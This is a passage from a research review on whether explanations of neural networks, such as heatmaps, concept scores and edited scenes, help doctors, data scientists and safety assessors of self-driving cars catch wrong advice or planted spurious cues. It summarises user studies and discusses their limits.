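Explanations can help when the advice is right. In a second X-ray study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians only correct suggestions, some with a mark on the image showing where the problem was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among non-radiologists. The 3.4% improvement among radiologists was not significant, but a significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups differ.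 Because none of the advice was wrong, the study couldn't measure overtrust.

Prinster and colleagues (*Radiology*, 2024) did include wrong AI advice in their study of 220 physicians, which compared marks on the X-ray with a more general kind of explanation. The marks led to better diagnoses when the AI was right. Whether the AI was right or wrong, they also made physicians decide faster whether to follow its advice, which the researchers treated as a measure of trust. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ between the two kinds of explanation.

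For many decisions in intensive care, nobody knows the right answer. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most. Compared with no advice, the AI's recommendations shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one. For the blood-pressure drug, the shift was the same with and without the explanation.

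So it was the recommendation that influenced the doses, and years of experience made almost no difference. The experiment measured this influence but, with no agreed correct dose, could not show how much of it was overtrust. Nagendran and colleagues also describe an earlier study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, in which explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

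The largest set of experiments outside medicine is about hiring. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with a total of 1,403 people. Participants reviewed 16 CVs and decided whether each applicant met the criteria for a job. Some received advice, supposedly from a colleague or from AI software, and a quarter of it was wrong.

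| Experiment | Participants | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 370 students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Advice only | 242 personnel staff | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |
| Heatmaps for some | 328 students | 70.6% | 78.4% | 61.1% |
| Heatmaps for some, no time limit | 143 students | 72.7% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Bar charts for some | 320 students | 72.0% | 76.9% | 63.0% |

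Wrong advice lowered the personnel staff's scores by about 12 points and those of the students in the matching experiment by about 11, so professional experience did not protect the staff. But they had worked in the field for only three years on average, and colleagues with 20 years of experience might respond differently.

The explanations did not reduce the damage from wrong advice. People who had them scored between 0.7 and 1.7 points higher overall than people who had only the advice, but Cecil and colleagues found no significant effect on accuracy in any of the three experiments. All the participants in those experiments were students, though between a quarter and a half had some experience of personnel work. The paper is therefore good evidence that wrong advice misleads professionals, but only indirect evidence about how explanations affect them.

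The bar charts did affect confidence. Students who received wrong advice without a chart were less sure of their decisions than students who received no advice, while those who received it with a chart were more sure. The charts removed a drop in confidence that might prompt someone to look again.

Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps pointed at the wrong part of the image, and participants did no worse with them than with the wrong answer alone. Hunsicker and colleagues' distorted charts and Kayser and colleagues' written reasons did more harm, and both seemed to support the wrong answer. This fits the idea that an explanation does extra damage when it makes a wrong answer look well reasoned, and otherwise adds little harm.

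### What experts report and what they do

In the 2021 X-ray study, radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but they followed it just as often as advice labelled as a colleague's. The label did not affect the other doctors' ratings. The radiologists were better protected against bad advice than the other doctors, but the label made no difference to this, so suspicion of AI does not explain it. In the 2023 study, radiologists no longer rated AI-labelled advice lower, and they were slightly more confident in their diagnoses when they thought an AI had advised them.

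The intensive-care doctors rated the explanations poorly for usefulness, averaging 2.2 out of 5 among doctors in training and 2.0 among senior doctors. Some commented that the patient data the AI had emphasised made no physiological sense. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor followed the AI's explained recommendations, so the researchers doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts. The evidence for that conclusion is slightly weaker than it seems, because the explanations had no extra influence on average, which left little for the ratings to predict. But it does show that doctors who rated the explanations poorly still followed the advice that came with them.

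Self-reports are sometimes accurate. In the 2020 survey of data scientists, people who were confident that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of .49. They were rating a skill they were using at the time, and reading a value off a chart gives people some feedback about whether they can do it, but they get no such feedback about how much a chart has swayed their opinion of a model.

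An assessor may honestly report that they gave the heatmaps little weight and based the approval on the driving tests, but still be wrong. They may have asked for fewer tests after seeing the heatmaps. Detecting this influence would require comparing the decisions of assessors who saw the heatmaps with those of assessors who didn't.

### Which expert does an assessor resemble?

No experiment on certified safety assessors seems to have been published, for cars or any other product. A road trial of CW-Net, an explainable driving network, involved a trained safety driver behind the wheel, but a safety driver's job is to take over the car, not to approve it. It is still unclear how far the results from data scientists and doctors apply to safety assessors.

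Engineers who build safety cases are similar to the data scientists in Kaur's studies, and often have more experience. They can run their own tests on the network, and the 2024 experiment suggests that they should do so before looking at the charts. The main risk is that a clear chart makes them stop investigating early.

Assessors differ from both kinds of expert. The European rules require them to know the safety standards but do not mention machine learning, so an assessor may read a heatmap much as a person without an AI background would. Assessors do know the task as drivers, and they know that a pedestrian stepping off the kerb is a good reason to brake, but this only helps them judge whether an explanation is plausible. A radiologist can catch a wrong diagnosis because the evidence against it is on the X-ray. In the clip of the woman at the kerb, the car does the right thing, so an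 experienced driver has no mistake to notice.

The assessor also judges a whole system, while doctors judge one patient at a time and often learn later whether they were right. The closest match in the experiments is the deployment question in the 2020 survey, where data scientists decided whether a model was ready for use after seeing some examples of its explanations. Scrambled explanations made them doubt the model but didn't make them less willing to deploy it. The same response from an assessor would be a serious failure, because approval puts cars on the road.

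Some of assessors' working practices should protect them. They have weeks, while participants in these studies had minutes. More time may not be enough, since people in the hiring experiments were about as vulnerable to wrong advice when the time limit was lifted. The habit of asking for other evidence is more promising. In the 2020 survey, some people gave low deployment ratings because they had seen no error statistics or confidence intervals, and they wanted more tests. Assessors learn to ask for such evidence and have the authority to insist on it.

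Developers know that explanations can win over a reviewer. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 people who built or worked with machine-learning models at 20 companies. Many said that persuading others in their organisation to trust a model often came before other uses of explanations. A data scientist in banking described giving internal auditors the tools and plots they needed to explain the models to their superiors. As the auditors' trust grew, the team gained more freedom over which models it used and how closely it monitored them. A few participants suggested that merely including an explanation reassured people, because it signalled due diligence.

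Hong and colleagues interviewed model builders rather than the bank's auditors, so nobody knows whether the auditors were too trusting. The explanations led to less monitoring of the model, which may have been justified. But this case is the closest the research comes to an assessor's position.

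## Can reviewers find a defective network by looking at its explanations?

The 2020 survey asked data scientists whether a model was ready for deployment, and other researchers have run experiments on that decision. They train a network with a known flaw, show people its explanations, and ask them whether they would recommend it. None of the participants were safety assessors.

### Planting a defect and proving it is there

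The fullest experiment is by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They worked with networks that read X-rays of hands and knees or identify dog breeds. To plant a spurious cue, they altered the training images of only one class. One network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, and the researchers pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the images of children before puberty. A network trained on those images can recognise that age group from the tag. The other two cues were a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

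A network may not learn to use the cue, so the researchers checked with what they call the spurious score. They took images that did not contain the cue and that the network did not assign to the cue's class. Then they added the cue and measured how often the network switched to that class:

*S* = P( *f*(*x* + *c*) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* )

Here *x* is a clean image, *c* is the cue, *f* gives the class the network chooses, and *j* is the class that went with the cue in training. If adding the tag makes the network switch to "before puberty" on 180 of 200 such X-rays, the score is 0.9. The researchers counted a network as defective if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

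Suppose all of a driving network's training footage comes from one city where the road authority paints a white bar on the kerb beside every pedestrian crossing, and the network learns to brake for the bar. An engineer could compute its spurious score by taking clips without a bar in which the car drives on, painting a bar onto the kerb, and counting how often the car brakes. A high score would show that the network relies on the bar. But the more dangerous failure is that the car may not brake at a crossing in a city without the bars. The score doesn't measure this, because a network that brakes for bars could also brake for pedestrians. To test for it, the engineer would also have to erase the bar from clips of real crossings, as with the bollard.

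Ordinary test results can make such a network look better than a sound one. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos. They measured performance as the probability that a network gives a random dog photo a higher "dog" score than a random cat photo. On test photos with the same uneven watermarks, these networks scored 0.92, while networks trained and tested without watermarks scored 0.90. When the watermark appeared equally often on both animals, the networks trained with uneven watermarks scored only 0.79. Test drives in the city with the painted kerbs would resemble the first test, so the network would do well.

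### Would you deploy it?

Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of machine learning. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a network that classifies dog breeds for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

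Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none:

- Heatmaps made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient scores over many slightly noisy copies of an image.
- Concept scores from a method called TCAV. This goes a step beyond a concept readout, because it estimates how much the network's output would change if its internal activity moved towards the concept.
- The training images with the most influence on the network's answer, meaning those that would change its error most if they counted for more in training.
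- Only the network's predictions, for the control group.

The researchers also randomly divided participants into two groups and explicitly warned one of them about possible spurious cues. The paper calls the other group "blinded", but a blinded review withholds information that could bias reviewers, whereas this warning would have helped them. The table gives the median ratings, with an asterisk where the paper reports a significant difference from the control group.

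| What participants saw | Normal network, unwarned | Normal network, warned | Defective network, unwarned | Defective network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who were given concept scores rejected the defective network, with a median of 2. Warned participants who were given heatmaps or influential training images stayed undecided, although they knew what kind of flaw to look for.

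Explanations did not make people overtrust the defective network in this experiment. Unwarned people who saw only predictions rated it 4, and those who saw any of the three explanations rated it 3, so the explanations lowered their confidence somewhat. The study is still evidence that people fail to detect a flaw. A 3 is undecided, though, and an assessor has to approve or refuse. The influential training images also lowered the unwarned rating of the normal network from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more doubtful about any network.

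The warning may have had a similar effect. Warned or not, people who saw concept scores rated the normal network one point higher than the defective one, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. But warned people who saw only predictions rated the defective network above the normal one, so concept scores did help compared with having no explanation. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Some asterisks appear beside medians identical to the control group's, so the averages differ in ways the table doesn't show.

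### People go by the predictions

Much of the hope that explanations expose spurious cues comes from demonstrations such as one by Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the classifier less after seeing its explanations. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) object in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the classifier was simple and its bias obvious.

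In their own experiment, 64 people with technical backgrounds studied 12 photos along with a network's answers, then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in a similar new photo. Those who also saw heatmaps for the 12 photos were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest (p = .045), and they were no more confident. When people with heatmaps listed features they thought the network responded to, 84% were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or an outline. Without heatmaps, the figure was 55%, and people more often mentioned the background or the colours. Blur and poor lighting affect the whole picture, so a heatmap could draw a reviewer's attention away from them.

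In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. Each tester saw photos of dogs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the network was ready for sale. A network that relied on the background got median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 out of 5 with three kinds of heatmap, while a normal network got 4, 4 and 3. Most testers said the first network's heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended it. They were much firmer in rejecting a network whose top layer the researchers had reset, citing its wrong predictions. The paper concludes that people fail to identify defective networks from heatmaps. Medians of 2 suggest that many testers did notice something, but they all saw heatmaps, so it's unclear how much these helped.

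People who judge a network by its answers will seldom reject a defective one if the cue it relies on is always present. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) separated the quality of the explanations from that of the predictions. They had 1,058 online workers guess people's ages from photos, most with the help of a network's estimate. The estimates always came from the same good network, but the heatmaps used to explain them could come from that network, from one trained to rely on background brightness, or from random points around the edge of the photo.

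The faulty heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, which the researchers measured by how close people's guesses were to the network's. A moderate drop with the random heatmaps remains possible. Participants also rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving genuine heatmaps 5.37 out of 7, those from the flawed network 5.05 and random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the network did badly at recognising faces, but added that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". This was sensible, because the network's age estimates were good. An assessor might reason the same way about a strange heatmap for a car that stops correctly at a crossing.

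*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) gives a reason to doubt that heatmaps tell people much about a network. In the study, 320 lay people judged whether a network had labelled photos correctly. For photos from a general collection, people with a standard heatmap were right 72.6% of the time. People did about as well with only the network's confidence score (72.4%), or with a heatmap from a separate program that marked the most eye-catching object and had no access to the classifier (72.1%). People who saw three similar training photos did best, at 76.1%, and in a small test, 11 AI experts also did better with the photos than with heatmaps. For dog breeds, which are harder, people did worse with the similar photos (57.2%) than with the confidence score alone (61.7%).

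Real explanations can help somewhat when people compare two models. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 online workers which of two models would predict Airbnb prices more accurately. One was trained on listings from New York, where the test took place, and the other on listings from Los Angeles. The Los Angeles model had looked better in validation, as the network from the city with the painted kerbs would. People chose correctly 54.8% of the time with charts of randomly generated scores and 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts. Charts of two simpler models, which are supposed to be easy to interpret, helped no more than the random ones.

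### Why someone has to suspect the cue first

The heatmaps in the 2022 study could reveal a cue that people can see. Adebayo and colleagues compared the defective networks' heatmaps of tagged hand X-rays with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. Identical images score 1 for similarity, and unrelated images score close to 0. The heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but only 0.13 to 0.21 when the cue was the blurred background. However, the researchers knew which images to look at and what to look for.

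A reviewer without that knowledge has to choose an image that contains the cue, ask for the heatmap of the output that the cue drives, and recognise that the highlighted patch shows the cue. The patch on the painted kerb, like the one on the bollard, could be mistaken for attention to the pedestrian. In a clip without a bar, the heatmap would have no cue to highlight.

Concept scores depend even more on prior suspicion, because they cover only the concepts that someone chose to test. A developer will test pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, but is unlikely to test painted kerbs without a reason to suspect them. In the 2022 study, the scores for the other concepts gave no detectable sign that a network was defective.

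The influential training images could reassure reviewers even when the network is defective. For a clip in which the car stops at a crossing, they would show other crossings, all with a bar. In the X-ray networks, planting a cue increased the share of influential images that came from the correct class, so the defective network looked better by this measure. The researchers warn of "illusory confidence".

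A reviewer who does suspect a cue has to deal with false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps marked the tag to some extent even when the network did not use it. Clark and colleagues tested five heatmap methods and found that they highlighted a watermark whether or not it had been useful in training, and even when the network had never seen one before. Whether a photo had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the heatmaps gave that area, while the network's training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter. Clark and colleagues used cat-and-dog classifiers and left the methods at their default settings, so the result may not hold everywhere. But a white bar on a dark kerb is a high-contrast shape that an edge filter picks out, so a highlight on it would be weak evidence that the network brakes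 for it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a visible cue the reviewer already knows about. The evidence for this from people is largely one group's median in one experiment, though the way the methods work also supports it. But most of the quality testers in 2020 noticed that something was wrong even though nobody had told them about the backgrounds, and some of Kaur and colleagues' data scientists spotted the planted spike in the income chart. So reviewers tend to find the defects they already suspect, plus some large and visible ones.

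### Concepts, sparse features and edited images

Concept-based methods have the best record of helping people find flaws. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) cite four studies in which these methods helped, including the 2022 study, where only warned participants rejected the defective network. They note that the flaws in this earlier work were typically easy to isolate, such as a watermark that fits into a small patch of a medical image. A road scene, by contrast, contains many features at once.

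Their own experiment, funded by a research centre at Germany's Federal Railway Authority, is about railway safety. The 59 participants, from a university's pool of volunteers, saw photos of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. The explanation was five other photos that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If the backgrounds of these photos varied, the AI was ignoring the background, as it should, but if all five had the same background as the original, it was using it. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

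The AI that used the background scored 55.0 on average and the one that ignored it 53.6, not a significant difference. The background made less than five points' difference for 40 of the 59 participants. Of the rest, 14 preferred the AI that relied on it and five preferred the one that didn't. When the five photos varied in how far the person stood from the tracks, which is highly relevant to danger, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same, in effect rewarding the AI for using an irrelevant feature in place of a relevant one.

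An instruction video had told the railway participants that if the photos are too similar, the AI may not cope with new situations. This warning was general and used a dog as its example, whereas the warned participants in 2022 were told about the spurious cues themselves. An assessor who has read that networks can learn shortcuts has also had only a general warning. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have ignored the background because they rated how much each feature matters to danger, instead of asking how the AI was using it. In Müller's earlier *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), participants rated concept photos that generalised sensibly as low as photos that were systematically wrong. Both studies used a simulated AI, and the 2026 participants were novices, so railway experts might do better.

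Some 2025 experiments tell participants what to look for. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explained shortcut learning to participants with the example of wolves and snow, then asked them to mark irrelevant concepts in a list that included planted candidates. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked participants to rate how much a hate-speech classifier seemed to rely on racial bias. They detected the bias better when word highlights didn't show the direction of each word's effect on the verdict. Both are versions of the warned condition, and an assessor would first need someone to tell them what to suspect.

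Sparse autoencoders might help supply the information reviewers need. They break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that the three most important features carried nearly all the useful information about whether a model had learned from toxic comments. This is evidence that the information is available, but the study used a language model in place of human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would use this information.

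Other researchers search for possible shortcuts automatically. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the parts of a recording that drive a sound classifier's decisions, have AI models describe them in words, and collect recurring descriptions for a person to check. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports explanations that mixed relevant concepts with spurious ones, such as water in pictures of ships. The researchers themselves judged which concepts were relevant. A similar method for driving networks might list "painted kerb", which a reviewer could then test. But automatic discovery can miss the cue. When Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments to find concepts, it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of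 the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

People may not need an explanation method if they can see enough of the network's behaviour. For *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two kinds of block-shaped animal that differ in the position of their legs. They biased the training images so that colour and block shape also helped predict the class. In the main study, 192 online participants who had academic degrees and passed the researchers' checks judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network.

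| What participants saw | Correct answers overall | Correct about colour | Correct about background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 images sorted by the network's output | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Images altered step by step to change the output | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically discovered concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, so the concepts misled people. Similarly, in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions with uninformative explanations than with none. The altered images were not significantly better overall than the sorted ones, but they made the colour bias easier to find. They also changed the background very slightly, which led some people to think the background mattered. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends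 changing only one concept in each altered image.

An assessor could ask for clips sorted by how hard the car braked. This would reveal a cue that only sometimes accompanies the right feature, like the colour of the block animals, but not the painted kerb, because every clip with a crossing also has a bar. The assessor would need altered clips, and someone would have to think of the bar before making them. The participants in Sixt and colleagues' study had an easier task because the questions named each attribute.

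Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that people will reject the network, either. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people judged a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of the 3s that the defective network received in 2022 may therefore have come from people who saw the flaw but did not think it mattered enough to reject the network.

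## What have studies of driving explanations found?

Most experiments on driving explanations have studied passengers. Participants sit in a simulator or watch a video, hear explanations of a self-driving car's actions, and say how safe they feel. In the two experiments that included wrong explanations, people trusted the car less when the explanations were wrong. This seems to be evidence against overtrust, but it may not apply to assessors, because participants could see the errors by looking at the road and assessors have to worry about errors that can't be seen there.

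### Explanations that contradict the road

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say*, showed 232 people in the United States short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. The researchers recruited them from mailing lists and a pool of undergraduates, and their average age was 23.6. Each person watched nine scenes three times each, such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or another car cutting in. The car drove the same way in all three viewings of a scene, but the explanation, which appeared as text on the dashboard and played as speech, changed.

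When the car slowed for a pedestrian, the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another version had the right action but the wrong reason, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. In the worst version, both were wrong, and the explanation was that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

| Average rating (0 to 10) or share | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
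|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

All the differences between columns were statistically significant. The researchers had not expected confidence in the driving to fall, since the driving was the same in all three versions. Among videos with a wrong announced action, confidence in the driving was about half a point lower if carrying out that action would have caused a crash.

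The drop in confidence was reasonable up to a point. If a car's dashboard shows "cyclist" for a pedestrian, the car may have a perception fault that will affect its driving later. But if a separate model writes the explanations, the mistake may come from that model alone and have nothing to do with the driving. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could reassure riders that a car can still drive well when its explanation is wrong, but warn that this would be misleading if the driving and explanation systems are connected. Such reassurance would be counterproductive for an assessor, because a wrong explanation is a reason to investigate.

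The result is also a concern, because people judged the car partly by its explanations. Their confidence in the driving changed by more than two points out of ten while the driving stayed the same. If a bad explanation can lower that rating, a good one may raise it. The experiment can't show whether it does, because nobody rated the videos without explanations. Without them, confidence might have been higher or lower than 5.16.

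The design probably also made the errors easier to notice, because participants heard three explanations of the same event and could compare them, whereas a passenger on a real journey hears only one. Afterwards, participants rated the accuracy of the explanations as more important to their decisions than the car's driving ability, though the researchers acknowledge that the experiment itself may have caused this. Participants who said they knew more about self-driving cars were more confident in the driving (a correlation of .36). That figure averages their ratings over right and wrong explanations, so it doesn't show whether these participants were better at noticing errors.

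A smaller experiment, reported in *A Transparency Paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), compared detailed explanations with vague ones. The 39 participants, who included students and university staff, took three simulated rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality headset. On one ride the explanations were vague, with pedestrians described as "road users", anything else that moved as a "vehicle", and a red light as a "traffic sign". On the other two, they were detailed enough to reveal when the car had misidentified something, such as a pedestrian labelled as a cyclist. The researchers added these mistakes to the explanations on purpose and made sure that they did not affect the driving.

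| Ride | Wrong explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Urge to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | None visible | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Detailed, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Detailed, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

The ratings are averages on a seven-point scale. People felt significantly less safe with many visible errors than with few. They were also more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the others. Average safety ratings for the vague ride and the detailed ride with few errors were almost the same, and the difference was not significant, although according to the paper's abstract, vague explanations lowered people's sense of safety.

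Omeiza and colleagues ask whether passengers need to know about errors that do not affect the ride, but note that operators and developers benefit from knowing. Assessors need this information even more. A vague explanation such as "stopping because of a road user" would still be true if the car had mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, so a reviewer could not detect the mistake from it. Passengers in this experiment felt about as safe with vague explanations as with detailed ones that were nearly all correct.

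### What a passenger can't see

In both experiments, people could find the mistakes by looking through the windscreen. Kaufman and colleagues point out that driving is unusual in this way, because anyone with basic knowledge of driving can see when an explanation mentions a cyclist who isn't there, whereas spotting a wrong diagnosis takes medical training.

But nobody can see what caused the network to brake. Suppose again that, in the clip of the woman at the kerb, the network braked for the yellow bollard and the dashboard displayed "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Kaufman and colleagues classed this exact explanation as accurate, because they wrote the explanations themselves and checked them against the scene. In their experiment, a car that braked for bollards would have been in the group with the highest ratings.

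The passenger experiments tested how people respond to explanations that misdescribe the scene, but not to explanations that describe the scene correctly and misrepresent how the network made its decision. A developer is likely to notice and fix explanations that contradict the scene before sending out the file, so the remaining explanations that misrepresent the network would be those that match the scene.

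The software behind Omeiza and colleagues' rides shows how an unfaithful explanation can come about without any intent to deceive. It uses a second model, a set of decision trees trained on annotated driving data, which works as follows:

1. The second model predicts what the car will do, given a description of the scene.
2. The software compares the prediction with what the car actually did in the simulator.
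3. If they match, it traces the path through one of the trees, picks out the features that mattered most, and puts them into a sentence template.
4. If they don't match, it uses fixed rules and the simulator's own record of the scene to produce a sentence anyway.

Even when the prediction matches, the features come from the second model, which may have reached the same answer as the car for a different reason. When it doesn't match, the fallback rules still give the passenger a fluent sentence, which hides the mismatch. This was sensible for a study of passengers' feelings, which needed an explanation for every event. In a safety file, however, the mismatches might be the most useful part, because they show when the model that was supposed to explain the car could not predict it.

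### Counting preference as trust

Developers of new explanation systems often run a simpler test of whether people like the explanations. *What's Happening* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that combines a map, a bird's-eye view and spoken explanations from a language model. The researchers recruited 20 volunteers from universities, chosen for being comfortable with self-driving cars, and asked them to rate their trust after simulated rides without the system. At least a day later, the same people took the rides with it. The share who gave a trust score of 3 or less out of 5 fell from 47.4% to 14.2%, which the researchers describe as direct proof that the system works.

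Nobody in this study saw a wrong explanation, so the results can't separate justified trust from overtrust. Everyone also got the explanations second, after taking the same kinds of ride once, and might have felt more at ease by then even without them.

The paper also reports 19 valid participants, but not all of its percentages fit that number. Those from before the system was added do (47.4% is nine of 19), but those from afterwards fit 14 people (7.1% is one, 21.4% is three and 64.3% is nine). If five people's answers are missing from the second set, some of the rise in trust could reflect who dropped out.

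A more recent example is UniDrive (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system that processes driving video, describes the main hazard in words and draws a box around it. In the study, 25 licensed drivers aged 20 to 32 compared its output with that of an older video model, Video-LLaMA, on 30 difficult scenes. They saw the two explanations side by side and chose the better one on three criteria.

| Criterion | Chose UniDrive | Chose Video-LLaMA | No preference |
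|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for a safe decision | 74.7% | 20.0% | 5.3% |
| Accuracy in describing the scene | 76.8% | 18.8% | 4.4% |
| Trustworthiness | 82.0% | 12.9% | 5.1% |

Participants judged trustworthiness by choosing which AI they would trust more in their own car. Their choice doesn't show that the preferred system deserves trust, since both could be unreliable. They also chose UniDrive more often for trust than for accuracy, so some of them trusted it more without having found its description more accurate. The drivers had seen only descriptions and boxes, so they knew nothing about how either system would drive a car.

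UniDrive did better on automatic tests, but the tests of its descriptions measure plausibility, based on how closely the wording matches what human annotators wrote. The boxes are more useful to a reviewer because anyone can check whether they surround the right object, though this compares the boxes with the road and not with how the network made its decision.

Gao and colleagues also published failures. In one scene, the annotators had marked a pedestrian in the car's lane and written that the driver should brake and yield. UniDrive instead picked out a large vehicle parked at the roadside and recommended moving slightly and passing it. The vehicle was there, and a driver might say the same about it. Someone who read the recommendation without looking for the pedestrian would have little reason to object.

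### Hidden flaws and edited scenes

A few driving studies do hide a flaw in the network and test whether people can find it. *OCTET* (Zemni et al., 2023) explains a driving decision by changing the scene until the decision changes, a method called counterfactual explanation. A typical network classifies a photo by whether the car may go left. The software searches for a similar photo that gets a different answer, for example by moving a parked car or changing its appearance. It can alter objects one at a time, so a person can see which change mattered. This is like the engineer's test with the bollard, except that the software looks for the edit.

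Presentation slides by Zablocki (2025) summarise the user study, in which two groups of 20 people studied a driving classifier without being told that it was flawed. Nobody in the group without explanations found the flaw, but 13 of the 20 people who saw the altered images did. Those who saw the images also predicted the classifier's decisions on new photos more accurately, at 70% compared with 52%. Guessing would score 50% if there were only two possible answers, so the people without explanations had learned almost nothing about the network.

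The groups were small, but a gap of 13 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance. This is the best evidence in the driving research that explanations can expose a defect, and the result is better than those for heatmaps with dog-breed networks. It also fits Sixt and colleagues' finding that altered images made a colour bias easier to see. However, the software can reveal only cues it can edit. If its image generator can move cars but can't change the paint on a kerb, a network that brakes for painted kerbs could pass unnoticed.

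Explanations that show an altered scenario don't always help people understand a failure. *ACTER* (2024) describes a method for explaining why a learned driving policy crashed on a simulated highway. The method finds an earlier action that led to the crash and an alternative that would have prevented it. In the user study, some non-experts got the full explanation, while others were told only which action was to blame. Those who got the full explanation were no better at diagnosing or correcting the failure.

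Both groups had some explanation, so the study doesn't show that explanations are useless for diagnosing crashes. The study also tested a different skill, because participants knew that the car had crashed and had to work out how to fix it, whereas the people in Zablocki's summary had to discover that something was wrong.

An assessor's position is closer to the one Zablocki describes, as long as the assessor can run the search on new scenes and isn't limited to the altered photos the manufacturer chose to keep.

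### A planner that decides through named concepts

In the most ambitious driving study, the explanation is built into the network, called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network). Researchers at MIT and Motional, a robotaxi developer, created it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described an early version, and a later one appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

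An ordinary planner turns the sensor data *x* into an internal summary of the scene, *z*, and then computes the car's path from *z*. The planner can ignore an ordinary concept readout, but CW-Net puts the concept scores in its way:

*x* → *z* → *c* → path

Here *c* is the list of concept scores, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner receives only *c*, so its output depends only on those scores. The display in the car shows the same scores. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls these explanations "causally faithful" and contrasts them with natural-language explanations, which may be easy to understand but inaccurate. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the paper's senior authors, says this design reduces driving performance by less than 1% compared with leading planners.

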